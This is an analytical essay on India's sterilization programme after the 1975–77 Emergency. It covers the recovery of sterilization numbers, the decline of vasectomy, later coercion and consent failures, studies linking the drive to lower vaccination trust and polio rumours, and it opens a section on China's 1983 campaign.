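In the year after the Emergency, the total number of sterilizations fell by 89%, with vasectomies down 97% and tubectomies down 63%. But officials had forced the numbers up in 1976–77, and the 1977–78 total was almost the same as that of 1973–74, after the boom in vasectomy camps had ended. The drive had also left fewer candidates for sterilization. The size of the fall therefore reflects how abnormal 1976–77 was more than how much trust people had lost. Vasectomies are a partial exception, since they fell to less than half their 1973–74 level.

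Contraceptives that had played little part in the drive are a better test of whether distrust spread. IUD insertions fell by 44% in 1977–78, and the number of condoms distributed fell by 13%. Some couples may have been avoiding anything connected with family planning. But the staff had also just lost the political pressure that had kept them working, and Gulhati described the campaign that summer as running "in low gear". IUD insertions passed their 1976–77 level in 1979–80, and condom distribution did the same a year later.

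Sterilization recovered quickly too. The total passed its 1974–75 level in 1978–79, while Janata was still in office, and its 1975–76 level in 1981–82. It almost doubled in the two years after 1980–81, under Indira Gandhi's new government. The United Nations gave her its Population Award in 1983 (Woskie, 2022, *Rethinking Health System Accountability to Patients*). In March 1985 a critic complained in *Editorial Perspective* (1985) that health workers had so much family planning work that primary care had become "synonymous with birth control" for rural people.

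The yearly total of sterilizations then stayed between about 3.9 and 5.1 million for a quarter of a century. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that doctors performed 5.15 million operations in 2010–11, the highest count since the Emergency.

India's sterilization programme was larger in every year from 1982–83 to 2010–11 than in any year before 1976, which doesn't fit the common description of a long decline. The headline of Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* suggests that family planning never recovered from the Emergency drive. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a sociological paper, goes further and argues that the Indian state ended its population control policy after the Emergency. That is true of police raids and open compulsion, but not of the sterilization programme.

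Sterilizations have declined, but only recently. Outlook India puts the total at nearly four million in 2013–14, and it had fallen to about 3.5 million by 2019–20. The pandemic then closed operating theatres to routine surgery, and the National Health Mission's *Annual Report 2020-21* records a further fall of 25.7%. In an answer from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, the health minister Jagat Prakash Nadda had already given parliament two reasons for the decline, neither of which has much to do with the forced sterilizations of 1976. Couples were having fewer children, and the government was putting more emphasis on reversible methods.

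Vasectomy never regained its earlier share of sterilizations, but the annual number of vasectomies did recover for a time. It quadrupled in the decade after the Emergency, passing the 1974–75 level in 1983–84 and reaching 809,000 in 1986–87, then fell by 91% over the next ten years. Anyone who blames the Emergency for the end of vasectomy has to explain both the recovery and the later collapse.

### Operations and users

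Yearly operations are a flow, while the share of couples who rely on sterilization is a stock built up over decades. The two can move very differently, as MoSPI's *Couples Currently and Effectively Protected* makes clear. It estimates that sterilization protected 20.7% of couples of reproductive age in 1976–77 and 20.1% the year after. Operations had fallen by 89%, yet the number of protected couples hardly changed:

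22.25 million + 0.95 million new operations − 1.20 million couples leaving the count = 22.00 million

Couples leave the count mainly because the wife passes the age of childbearing, or because one of them dies.

The same lag affects the National Family Health Survey (NFHS), a large household survey that India has run since 1992–93. It interviews women aged 15 to 49 about the contraception they use, so a husband's vasectomy counts only while his wife is under 50. A woman who was 30 when her husband was sterilized in 1976 stayed in the survey's age range until about 1995. By the third round, in 2005–06, nearly every wife who had been older than 20 during the Emergency had aged out. *Down But Not Out* (Jacobstein, Radloff and colleagues, 2023), a study of vasectomy worldwide, explains that the share of women relying on vasectomy falls whenever there are too few new operations to offset the women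 who age out and keep up with population growth.

*Disappearing male sterilization in India* (Salve and Shekhar 2023) reports that the share of married women relying on vasectomy for contraception fell over successive survey rounds, from 3.4% in 1992–93 to 1.9%, 1.1% and then 0.3% in 2015–16. Much of that fall occurred because couples who had relied on vasectomy since the 1970s grew too old to be included in the surveys. New operations had dropped earlier, mostly between 1987 and 1997, so the surveys alone make men's retreat from vasectomy look later than it was.

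The surveys can also be used to check the yearbooks, whose figures come from staff with targets to meet. The two sources nearly agreed about sterilization in 1992–93, when the survey found that about 31% of women relied on their own or their husband's operation and the yearbooks estimated 30.3%. But the yearbooks put IUD users at 6.3% of couples, compared with 1.9% in the survey. Either staff had reported insertions that never took place or many women had soon had the devices removed. The reported rise in IUD insertions during the 1980s, from 628,000 to about five million a year, therefore overstates the growth in IUD use.

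Subject to that caution, the yearbooks' estimate of the share of couples using any method of contraception rose from 17.0% in 1975–76 to 23.5% in 1976–77, fell to 22.3% by 1979–80 and was back at 23.7% in 1981–82. If use had instead grown steadily from 1975–76, it would have reached about 25% by 1981–82 at the average pace of the previous nine years, or about 22% at the slower pace of the previous three. The actual figure lies between the two, so five years on, the Emergency sterilization drive had left contraceptive use roughly where it would have been anyway.

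### From men to women

The shift from sterilizing men to sterilizing women was well under way before the Emergency, which briefly reversed it. Tubectomies outnumbered vasectomies in 1973–74 and 1974–75. They had increased in nearly every year since the mid-1960s, while vasectomies had risen and fallen sharply with the sterilization camps.

But the old trend does not account for the whole increase in tubectomies. Between 1970–71 and 1974–75 they grew by about 13% a year. At that rate they would have reached 2.6 million by 1984–85, but the actual figure was 3.5 million. In 1985 the demographer Alaka Basu, whose work Woskie summarizes, considered whether men had become more resistant to sterilization, whether couples had come to prefer the woman's operation, and whether the programme had begun to promote it more. She chose the last explanation, attributing the pattern to "the changing preferences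 of the official family planning program itself".

According to this argument, the government had to play down vasectomy after 1977 because the anger of sterilized men and their families had helped bring down the previous government. It still wanted lower birth rates, however, and it could use the staff and operating capacity built up during the Emergency to sterilize women instead. This carried less political risk because women were less able than men to organize a protest. Many women also wanted some form of birth control, and the programme offered them little besides tubectomy, even if they would have preferred another method.

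Some evidence supports Basu. A 1983 conference on vasectomy concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of services in suitable places. The partial recovery of the 1980s also suggests that hundreds of thousands of men a year would have the operation when the programme offered it.

It is harder to establish why officials changed course, because the sterilization counts would look much the same if men had stayed away and staff had turned to the patients who remained. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* describes women joining the resistance during the Emergency because they felt that vasectomy emasculated their husbands. After 1977, women may have lacked anyone powerful to take up a protest against their own sterilization.

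### Other reasons for vasectomy's decline

Laparoscopic tubectomy spread at about the same time, in the 1980s. The surgeon works through a small cut near the navel with a fibre-optic instrument, and a skilled one can finish in five minutes. The woman can usually go home the same day. Before then, vasectomy had been much easier than tubectomy to perform outside a hospital. Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh had switched almost entirely to laparoscopy by 1983, and states that adopted it more widely also sterilized more women for each man. More women were also giving birth in hospitals, where doctors could sterilize them straight afterwards. Doctors did so about 334,000 times in 1982, roughly a tenth of that year's tubectomies.

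Laparoscopy probably explains much of the jump in 1982–83, when tubectomies rose by half. It cannot explain the start of the recovery, since women's operations had already doubled between 1977–78 and 1980–81. The link between laparoscopes and the ratio of women to men sterilized may also partly reflect states' earlier decisions to concentrate on women, which would have given them good reason to buy the equipment.

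Health workers' routines then kept the programme focused on women. Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), the village health workers who now recruit many of the patients, are all women and deal mostly with mothers. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 50 health workers for a 2012 report, cited by Woskie, and thought that this pattern and the memory of forced vasectomies had helped make female sterilization the main target. Salve and Shekhar find that persuasion by these workers does more than the size of the payment to bring women to the clinic. The government pays more for a vasectomy than for a tubectomy (1,500 rupees against 1,000, including the staff's share), but few men have one.

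Doctors often blame men's reluctance to have vasectomies on beliefs about virility. Shantha Kumari, an obstetrician quoted by ThePrint, said that a "patriarchial mindset" kept men from volunteering, and that most wives did not want their husbands to have a vasectomy when she suggested it. Such beliefs are common, but they don't explain change over time well, because they presumably existed in 1972, when 2.6 million men had the operation. They also appear not to be universal, as about 22% of Indian men surveyed in 2005–06 agreed that contraception was women's business and that men should not worry about it.

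Vasectomy has also declined in countries that had no Emergency. Jacobstein and colleagues estimate that the number of women worldwide who rely on a partner's vasectomy fell from 44 million in 2001 to 17 million in 2019. India and China account for part of that fall, so figures for individual countries are more useful. The share of women relying on vasectomy fell from 19.0% in 2002 to 9.8% in 2012 in Britain, from 19.5% to 10.1% over twenty years in New Zealand, and from 7.8% to 3.5% over eight years in Nepal. The share rose in South Korea, Taiwan and Colombia.

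Of the 84 low- and middle-income countries in the study, 75 had vasectomy rates below 1%. India's rate of 0.3% is therefore normal for this group, and the earlier period when millions of Indian men had the operation was unusual. Still, Nepal shares many of northern India's customs and has a rate about ten times as high, so the region's culture does not rule vasectomy out.

If memories of force had been the main reason vasectomy declined, it should have declined least where the Emergency was mildest. The table below compares sterilizations in excess of target with Salve and Shekhar's figures for the share of women relying on vasectomy.

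| | Excess over target, 1976–77 | Vasectomy, 1992–93 | Vasectomy, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haryana | 3.27 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 2.74 | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 1.09 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Maharashtra | 0.48 | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Tamil Nadu | 0.14 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Kerala | −0.07 | 6.5% | 0.1% |

The 2019–21 figures are more informative than those for 1992–93, which still include men sterilized in the 1970s, and they do not show the expected pattern. Vasectomy has almost disappeared from Kerala, which missed its target in 1976–77, and is most common, though still rare, in Haryana, where police raided Uttawar. In the northern hill state of Himachal Pradesh, the share more than doubled during the 1990s, from 3.2% to 7.3%. Six states are too few to settle the question, and stories of forced vasectomy spread well beyond the places where it happened. But the comparison makes it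 unlikely that local memories of coercion caused most of the decline in vasectomy.

The Emergency probably sped up the move away from vasectomy and made officials reluctant to reverse it. The rest of vasectomy's decline seems to have resulted from easier sterilization surgery for women and a health service focused on mothers, both of which could have begun without the Emergency.

### Targets and coercion after the Emergency

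India abolished national contraceptive targets in 1996, but districts kept setting their own. In 2012, health workers told Human Rights Watch about yearly quotas, withheld pay and threats of dismissal, mostly over female sterilization. One recruiter wrongly told women that if they wanted more children, a doctor could take out the rings used to block their fallopian tubes.

On the night of 7 January 2012, one surgeon with unqualified helpers sterilized 53 women in two hours at a government school in Araria district, Bihar. The building had no running water, and nobody examined the women beforehand to see whether surgery was safe. Devika Biswas, a local woman who saw the operations, took the case to the Supreme Court.

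While the case was pending, a worse disaster happened in the state of Chhattisgarh. In November 2014 a surgical team sterilized 83 women in about an hour and a half at a disused hospital near Bilaspur. Two days later the team operated on 54 more at three other sites. At least 60 of the women fell ill with vomiting, pain and difficulty in breathing, and 13 died soon after reaching hospital. Investigators found that the surgeon had used the same gloves, syringe and sutures throughout. The women had also taken substandard painkillers and antibiotics after surgery, and nobody has established whether the reused equipment or the drugs killed them. The case against the surgeon failed because he was a public servant and the state had not approved his prosecution. He blamed his superiors, who he said had given him targets.

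In September 2016 the Supreme Court held in *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* that such operations violated the women's constitutional rights to health and reproductive choice. It told the central government to end sterilization camps within three years, and told the states not to set targets that could lead health workers to push people into surgery.

Madhya Pradesh still set a quota in February 2020, when its government threatened to dismiss male health workers unless each persuaded at least one man to have a vasectomy. The state was worried about falling numbers. Deccan Herald's *Vasectomies fall in Madhya Pradesh, shows govt data; experts blame mindset* (2020) reported that vasectomies there had dropped from 9,957 in 2015–16 to 2,925 in 2018–19. The order caused an outcry and the government withdrew it. Quotas for women's operations had lasted for decades without a comparable reaction,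 which is roughly what one would expect if Basu is right. But one case proves little, and publicity may have mattered as much as the patients' sex, because a written threat of dismissal is easier to report than a supervisor's spoken instruction.

Even without open threats, a woman cannot meaningfully consent to sterilization if she does not know it is permanent. In the surveys of 2005–06 and 2015–16, one in three sterilized women said nobody had told them the operation was permanent, and about two in three had heard nothing about side effects (Singh, Singh and Singh, 2021, *Factors explaining the dominion status of female sterilization in India*).

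Woskie uses survey answers from more than 180,000 sterilized women to look for the causes. She checks conditions that are necessary for consent according to a World Health Organization statement, such as knowing that the surgery is permanent, having other methods to choose from and being free to decide. Among the predictors Woskie tested, those under the health system's control accounted for more than 70% of the variation in whether women knew that the operation was permanent. This implies that clinics could fix much of the problem by changing what they do, without waiting for women to become richer or better educated.

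More than 95% of the women rated their care highly, whether or not they had received the information they needed, so the ratings do not show who went without it. Regret was also fairly rare, at about 7% in 2015–16 (Bansal, Dwivedi and Shirisha, 2022, *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*). That low rate is somewhat reassuring, but women who wanted no more children might not regret an operation even if they had never properly agreed to it.

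Woskie treats uninformed consent as a form of coercion. The definition is defensible, but it covers much more than the force used in 1976, and some women may have forgotten what a nurse told them years before the interview. The survey figures show that the service that replaced mass vasectomy often failed to get proper consent, but they are not a count of women whom officials compelled.

### The newest figures and the meaning of "discredited"

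The health ministry released the results of the sixth National Family Health Survey, which covers 2023–24, in May 2026 (IANS, *Women’s health and digital inclusion see sharp improvement in India*, 2026). *Why Are Indian Women Still Bearing The Contraception Burden?* (Sruti, 2026) reports that 36.5% of married women in the survey had been sterilized and 0.5% relied on their husband's sterilization. That is 73 women for every man. The share of women sterilized has stayed between 36% and 38% in every survey since 2005–06.

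Female sterilization may have passed its peak among younger women. *The trends of female sterilization in India* (Bansal, Dwivedi and Ali, 2022) separates the effects of age, survey year and year of birth, and finds that sterilization was most common among women born in 1956 and less common among those born later. The women born in 1956 turned 20 during the Emergency and reached their late twenties in the early 1980s, when the programme was shifting its focus to women. Use of other methods has grown, with condoms rising from 2.4% of women in 1992–93 to 9.5% in 2019–21 and the pill from 1.2% to 5.1%.

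The Hindi newspaper Jansatta, citing official registration data for 2024, reports a fertility rate of 1.9 children per woman, down from 5.2 about 54 years earlier. A population replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1. Descriptions of the new survey differ slightly. Goyal and Acharya (2026), in *Development in transition*, say fertility has reached replacement level, while Mahapatra, Naik and colleagues, in *India’s sudden baby bust*, say it has dropped below that level.

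The first national survey found 41% of married women using some method of contraception in 1992–93, and the fifth found 67% in 2019–21. Family planning was therefore not discredited in the sense of Indians turning away from contraception. The yearbooks show at most a pause of about five years, which the drive itself partly caused by sterilizing so many couples at once.

The word "discrediting" fits compulsion much better than it fits family planning as a whole. No national government since 1977 has tried to revive compulsory sterilization, and the outcry in Madhya Pradesh suggests that a threat aimed at men can still embarrass a state government within days. Vasectomy was also discredited to some extent, although the Emergency was only one of several causes.

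Figures on contraceptive use do not measure whether people trusted the programme. A woman with three children who wants no more may accept a tubectomy from a clinic she distrusts, because it is the only method on offer and another pregnancy would be worse for her. Contraceptive use could therefore rise for forty years among people who remained suspicious of the staff providing it. Their suspicion would be easier to detect in services that they could refuse with little immediate harm to themselves.

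## Vaccination, hospital births and trust in Indian health services

Parents need some trust in a health worker to let them vaccinate a healthy child. They cannot see whether the vaccine has worked, because success means the child does not get the disease, and refusing it usually has no immediate consequences.

Parents in India had a particular reason to be wary of vaccination. Sur (2021) points out in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* that the ministry behind the sterilization drive launched the country's first immunization programme in 1978. The programme relied on the same community health workers and nurse-midwives to persuade parents. Some of these workers had misled people in 1976. Pai Panandiker, Bishnoi and Sharma, who surveyed four states about the drive, wrote that recruiters quietly told the more cautious patients that doctors could reverse the operation if they wanted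 another child.

### Siblings and neighbours

Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural households to look for an effect on vaccination and hospital births. Interviewers had asked women aged 15 to 50 which of their children had received vaccines and where they had given birth to the last two. Pelras and Renk compared children aged 6 or under, born after the new population policy of April 1976, with children aged 7 to 14.

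One version of the analysis compares siblings. If a mother had one child in 1973 and another in 1979, her caste, schooling and distance from a clinic were probably much the same for both, so these cannot easily explain why only the older child had a vaccine. The difference-in-differences test is whether the gap in vaccination between siblings was wider in states that had exceeded their sterilization targets by more. The other version compares all the older and younger children in a village. It is less strict, but it includes mothers who had children only before or only after April 1976, which nearly doubles the number of children.

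The table shows the estimated change in a state that performed twice as many sterilizations as its target, which is roughly what the average state did. The triple antigen vaccine protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The p-value is the probability of finding a change at least this large by chance if coercion had no effect.

| | Share of all children | Change, siblings | p-value | Change, same village | p-value |
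|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vaccine | 75% | −13.8 points | 0.014 | −13.6 points | 0.010 |
| Triple antigen vaccine | 20–22% | −7.3 points | 0.225 | −7.0 points | 0.061 |
| Hospital birth | 8% | −10.4 points | 0.163 | −6.0 points | 0.057 |

These effects are large relative to the share of children who had each vaccine. A drop of 13.8 percentage points from 75% is a relative decline of about 18%, and a drop of 7.3 points from 20% is a decline of about 37%. Pelras and Renk give slightly lower figures of 17% and 34%.

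They also calculate that six million fewer children received the triple antigen vaccine, which does not follow from their results. They start from 37 million Indian children aged six or under, and 7.3% of that is 2.7 million. The 37 million is also far too low for a country with around 20 million births a year, so the percentages are safer to quote than the number of children.

Triple antigen vaccination coverage rose in rural India as a whole, from about 19% among the older children to roughly a quarter among the younger ones. It rose less where the sterilization drive had been harsher, and in the harshest states it may have fallen.

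### Which results are weak

The survey covered thousands of children, but in only 16 states, and each state has a single value for coercion, which is the same problem as in Sur's election study. Pelras and Renk handle it more carefully than Sur, clustering the errors by state and using a bootstrap to correct for having so few clusters. A computer generates many artificial datasets in which coercion has no effect, keeping each state's children together, and the researchers count how often a gap as wide as the real one appears.

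If there were no effect, an estimate at least as large as the one found for "any vaccine" would occur in about one in a hundred datasets. For the triple antigen vaccine, the figure is about 6 in a hundred in the village comparison and more than 22 in a hundred in the sibling comparison, which would not normally count as evidence of an effect. But the sibling comparison uses only about half the children, and its estimate is almost the same as the village one, so its higher p-value may just reflect the smaller sample.

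The result for "any vaccine" is statistically the strongest, but the end of smallpox vaccination could have confounded it. India stopped vaccinating children against smallpox in the late 1970s, once the disease had gone. Among the older children, 83% had received some vaccine but only 19% the triple antigen, so many of them had probably received only the smallpox vaccine. When smallpox vaccination ended, more young children would have been left with no vaccine at all in states that offered little else than in states with better immunization services.

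The harsher states seem to have had weaker services. In a subsample of districts that came disproportionately from milder states, 39% of children had the triple antigen vaccine, compared with 22% overall. Part of the 14-point fall could therefore have happened without any loss of trust. The triple antigen estimate avoids this problem because doctors recommended that vaccine throughout the period.

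The younger children had also had less time to visit a clinic by 1982. If parents in the harsher states tended to vaccinate later, lower vaccination rates among their young children could reflect delay rather than neglect. To check this, Pelras and Renk restrict the triple antigen comparison to children who had reached the age of four by the Emergency or by the survey. The estimates barely change, at 6.3 and 7.0 points, but with the smaller sample neither is statistically significant.

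Of the three outcomes, hospital births have the least convincing evidence. Only 7% of the older children had been born in a hospital, so the share in a typical state could not have fallen by ten points. The estimate makes sense only if hospital births were growing in the milder states and not in the harsher ones, and such growth might have been unrelated to sterilization. When Pelras and Renk split the births into two-year groups, hospital births show a small peak just after the Emergency instead of the drop the theory predicts. They accept that this result is less robust than the vaccine results.

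They also tried to measure coercion by district, but had sterilization figures for about half the districts in the survey and had to estimate each district's target from its population. In the village comparison, doubling the target lowered the chance of receiving any vaccine by 4.7 percentage points and the triple antigen vaccine by 5.8, both highly significant with standard errors clustered by district. The state measure gives drops of 8.7 and 8.5 points for the same districts. The difference may come from errors in the estimated targets, which usually pull results towards zero, or people may have reacted to news from across their state as well as to events nearby.

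The 2023 published version of the study replaces the targets with a district measure that Pelras and Renk developed with Singh and Vincent, based on growth in the share of sterilized couples. The main finding still holds, most clearly for vaccination. In *Essays on Institutional Change in India and Nepal*, Renk (2023) also finds a substantial fall in vaccination and attributes it to a decline in trust.

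### Lost trust or lost services

The 1982 interviewers did not ask anyone about trust, so Pelras and Renk argue for it mainly by ruling out other explanations.

Data on breastfeeding do not support the idea that parents had become less attentive to their children in general, perhaps because the sterilizations had changed how many they could have. Breastfeeding is a useful check because it matters to a child's health but does not involve a clinic. Less attentive mothers might have breastfed for a shorter time, but Pelras and Renk find no significant change in its duration, which averaged about 19 months. The check is rough, since a mother may have reasons for breastfeeding that have little to do with her child's health. Birth rates do not support the idea either, since they fell by similar amounts in states with many sterilizations and states with few.

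A decline in the services themselves is harder to rule out. The ministry's yearbooks show that the numbers of health facilities and staff did not fall more in the harsher states, although the milder ones added primary health centres sooner after the Emergency. But these counts do not measure how many doses of vaccine reached villages. The new immunization programme began in 1978, midway through the relevant period, and states with well-run health departments could have introduced it faster. Pelras and Renk also raise the possibility that vaccinators were afraid to visit places where the sterilization drive had been brutal. In that case the drive would still be to blame, but parents might have accepted the vaccine if vaccinators had come.

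Pelras and Renk look for direct signs of distrust among voters and educated parents. States with more coercion turned more sharply against Congress in 1977, though they estimate little such effect at later elections. Among literate mothers, doubling the sterilization target lowered the chance that a child had the triple antigen vaccine by 18.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points among mothers who could not read. Pelras and Renk think educated people were more likely to have followed the news. Only 1.4% of Indians had been sterilized, so an effect this large must have included many families who had only heard about the drive.

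That reading is reasonable, but literate mothers were also the most likely to take up a new vaccine wherever a state supplied it. If states with milder sterilization campaigns supplied more of it, the gap between states would be widest among literate mothers even if nobody had lost trust.

Doubling the sterilization target lowered the chance of any vaccine by 6.5 percentage points in households that were non-Hindu or belonged to the lowest castes or to tribes, and by 15.5 points in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the trust explanation, because officials are thought to have singled out Muslims and tribal communities, who would therefore be expected to react most strongly. Pelras and Renk suggest that minorities may have withdrawn from health services everywhere, including in states where the drive was mild. In support of this, triple antigen coverage slipped between the older and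 younger children in minority households while it rose in the others. Comparing states cannot detect a nationwide withdrawal, so if one occurred, the true damage would be larger than the estimates.

Doubling the target reduced vaccination more in villages near a rural hospital, where people were more likely to have seen botched operations, which gives some support to the trust explanation. It lowered a child's chance of receiving any vaccine by 28 percentage points within five kilometres of a hospital and by 12 points farther away, though only 1,340 children lived in the closer villages.

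A loss of trust probably kept some children from being vaccinated in the years just after the Emergency. The pattern appears in comparisons of siblings and of neighbours, and with several measures of coercion. The number of children affected is uncertain because the end of smallpox vaccination could have distorted the most precise estimate.

### Distance from Delhi

Sur argues that the damage has lasted into the present. The vaccination study uses data on children under five from the National Family Health Survey of 2015–16, conducted nearly forty years after the drive. Comparing older and younger siblings would not show the drive's effect, because all the children were born long after 1976. Comparing states directly could also mislead, since officials might have pushed sterilization hardest in places where people already avoided the health service.

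Sur's solution is an instrument, a variable that affected how much coercion a state experienced but has no other connection with the outcome. The instrument is the distance from New Delhi to the state's capital, since Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest over the chief ministers of nearby states. Gwatkin found in 1979 that distance could account for two-thirds of the variation in excess sterilizations among states, although it had not mattered before.

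Suppose, using invented numbers, that states 1,000 kilometres nearer Delhi had two more units of excess sterilization and that their vaccination rate today is 6 percentage points lower. Dividing 6 by 2 gives an estimated drop of 3 points per unit. This estimate is valid only if distance from Delhi is related to vaccination through sterilization alone. If the states near Delhi would have been 6 points behind anyway, because they were poorer or had worse schools, the calculation would still give 3 points even though the true effect was zero.

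By this method, Sur estimates that the average excess in sterilizations, about 3.5 times the previous year's number, lowered the completion of all recommended vaccinations by 8.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the sample average of 32.1%. The effects were largest for vaccines due at birth. Mothers in the more heavily sterilized states were also more likely to give birth at home and less likely to have check-ups during pregnancy. When asked why they had not gone to a clinic, they were more likely to say that it was unnecessary, that their family would not allow it, or that they did not trust the clinic, but no more likely to mention cost or distance.

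Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, uses the same instrument to study why most Indian households pay private practitioners for basic care, even where a qualified government doctor will see patients for free. Most of these private practitioners have no medical qualifications. Sur estimates that the average excess in sterilizations reduced the use of public facilities by 18.6 percentage points, in a sample where 44.2% of households used them. In a separate survey from 2011–12, people in states with heavy sterilization had more confidence in private doctors and less in government ones.

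Those households cited "poor quality of care" as a reason for avoiding public clinics more often than households elsewhere did, but they were no more likely to cite long waits, absent staff or the lack of a nearby clinic. Sur concludes that the supply of care does not explain the difference and that the memory of 1976 might. But quality is part of supply, and these households may be describing the care at public clinics accurately.

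The whole argument depends on using distance from Delhi as an instrument for Sanjay Gandhi's influence, but, as in Sur's election study, the north also differed from the south in many other ways. In the 1982 survey used by Pelras and Renk, mothers in states where the sterilization campaign was harsher were noticeably less likely to be literate. Any lasting difference in how northern and southern states were governed would produce the same pattern as a lasting memory of the vasectomy camps.

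Sur has tested for this more thoroughly than most researchers. Distance does not predict how many extra sterilizations a state performed in 1975–76, and it does not reliably predict extra operations on women in 1976–77, when men were the main target. In the later study, distance was also unrelated to states' population growth, Muslim share, income per head or support for Congress before the drive.

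These checks strengthen the case that distance explains the sterilizations of 1976, which few people would dispute, but they are weaker evidence that distance affected vaccination only through those sterilizations. With so few states, a real difference in income or schooling can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Some states may also have built better clinics than others in the four decades after 1976, and no test of conditions before the drive can rule that out.

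One of Sur's results suggests that the instrument is also capturing broader regional differences. The vaccination study estimates that the average excess raised the share of children who had died before the age of five by 2.7 percentage points, against a sample average of 4.5%. It also estimates an 8.1-point fall in completed vaccinations, which implies one additional death for every three children who missed completing theirs. Home births and missed check-ups could explain some of the deaths, but an effect this large looks more like the general disadvantage of being born in northern India.

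Sur also uses a measure not based on distance, the 1977 Congress vote in each constituency. The results are similar, and this measure allows much finer comparisons. But people turned against Congress for many reasons besides vasectomies, so a low Congress vote is a poor indicator of where the sterilizations took place.

Any distrust that remained by 2015 did not prevent vaccination rates from rising. Pelras and Renk report that 62% of young children were fully immunized that year, and *Confronting Vaccine Hesitancy in India* gives a figure of 76.4% from the 2019–21 survey. This rise of 14 points in about five years is larger than the whole effect that Sur attributes to the Emergency.

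Singh and Vincent study the drive's effects outside the health service. They compare recorded crime before and after the drive in districts with above-average and below-average coercion, and find that violent crime rose by about 14.5% more in the harsher districts. Murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33%, while property crime hardly changed. Changes in reporting could explain part of the increase in rapes but are less likely to explain the murders. The sterilizations did not reduce fertility, so a change in family size is an unlikely cause. Singh and Vincent suggest trauma and threatened masculinity as causes, and they find lower life satisfaction among men in these districts and wider acceptance of violence against wives. But most of the perpetrators were too young to have been targets in 1976, and nobody has observed how the effect could have passed from one generation to the next.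 The harsher districts also had lower rates of female sterilization decades later, which is some evidence that the drive discredited the operation where officials had pushed it hardest.

### The polio rumours

Many of the parents in Sur's data were born after the Emergency, so if distrust did last for decades, it must have been passed on to them somehow. Rumours about the polio vaccine are the best-documented way this may have happened.

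When India held its first national polio immunization days in 1995, women queued at dawn with their babies. The campaign still missed large numbers of children, so in 1999 the government began sending vaccinators door to door, as *Involvement of Civil Society in India’s Polio Eradication Program* recounts. In 2002 polio spread across the north. Pelras and Renk quote a New York Times report from January 2003, in which officials and community leaders blamed the spread largely on a rumour that the polio drops were part of a government population-control scheme. One mother had heard in her Muslim neighbourhood that the drops would make her child sterile. *Vaccine Hesitancy as a Challenge or Vaccine Confidence as an Opportunity* mentions another false rumour, that the vaccine contained pig's blood.

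In 2006 Muslims made up 16% of Uttar Pradesh's population but 70% of its polio cases. Hussain, McGarvey and Fruzzetti (2015), in *Partition and Poliomyelitis*, studied why in Aligarh, a city in the state with a long history of religious riots. Over four months in 2009 they followed vaccination teams and interviewed 80 families and 27 people who worked on the programme. They connect the fear of sterilization to the sterilization drive of 1976–77, when Muslims had felt singled out, and cite the police raid on Uttawar. This study is the most direct evidence that people were still thinking of the Emergency when they refused a vaccine.

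But Muslims in Aligarh had other reasons to distrust the government. Many families had lived with suspicion since the partition of India and Pakistan in 1947. Around the time of the riots of 1990–91, Hindu nationalist politicians claimed that Muslims in the city's slums were multiplying and would soon outnumber Hindus. Those speeches could make a mother wonder why officials were so keen to give her child free drops, even if she did not remember the forced sterilizations of 1976. Residents also said the government had neglected Muslim neighbourhoods. Hussain and colleagues argue that poor conditions there helped the virus to spread and made the vaccine less effective, so refusals account for only part of the gap in polio cases.

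The rumour could also have arisen without the Emergency. The New York Times reported that no one knew how it had started, and as early as 1960 villagers in Mahomedpur had feared injections that would stop all births. *Gender Determinants of Vaccination Status in Children* names coercive population control as a reason for wariness in India. But it also quotes a Nigerian farmer who refused the polio vaccine in 2005 because he thought Europeans wanted to stop his people from having children. He complained that he could not get medicine for his children at the hospital, while polio vaccinators followed him home. Parents in poor districts of India could have noticed the same contrast.

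Some families refused polio drops for reasons that had nothing to do with sterility. Hussain, McGarvey and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Fear with Shifting Polio Eradication Strategies in India*, describe Hindu, Christian and Muslim parents in Aligarh who were tired of monthly doses that no one had explained. The programme was then using a vaccine against only one of the two remaining types of polio, but vaccinators usually just told parents it protected against "polio". Nearly nine in ten of India's cases in 2009 were of the other type. One Muslim father had given his son the drops regularly until the boy was seven, but the boy was crippled anyway. The father told the researchers he did not believe the story about sterilization, but he had stopped trusting the vaccine because of what had happened to his son.

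The Emergency probably made the sterility rumour easier to believe, especially for Muslims in the north, but it was one influence among several. The polio programme succeeded despite the refusals. Religious leaders who had at first kept quiet began to encourage vaccination. India still had 741 polio cases in 2009, almost half the world's total, but its last case occurred in January 2011 and the country was officially declared polio-free in 2014. Stories that vaccines cause sterility or impotence circulated again during the 2017 immunization campaign and, as Sur notes, when India began vaccinating adults against COVID-19.

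## China's 1983 sterilization campaign and the retreat of 1984

In 1983 China's doctors sterilized more than 20 million people, about two and a half times as many as India's had in 1976–77. No election followed, and the Communist Party is still in power. Yet within about a year the leadership admitted that officials had used coercion and began to let more rural couples have a second child. It is less clear whether village resistance forced that change.

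### The one-child rule and its enforcers

The Chinese state used the term "birth planning" for its system of birth limits, permits, fines and compulsory contraception. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) traces the idea to 1957, when Mao Zedong suggested that China plan reproduction the way it planned material production. By the early 1970s local officials received quotas for babies as well as for grain and steel. They urged couples to marry later, wait longer between births and stop at two or three children. Fertility fell from about six children per woman to fewer than three in little more than a decade.

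In mid-1978 the authorities began recommending one child per couple and two at most. Within months the recommendation had become "only one", according to Liang's essay on the policy's origins, *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*. The leaders wanted to keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. A group of scientists used computer models to persuade Deng Xiaoping, the country's new leader, that this required a one-child limit. White says the models relied on faulty and inadequate data. In September 1980 the party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members to set an example. The rule always had exceptions, mainly for ethnic minorities and for parents of a seriously disabled child.

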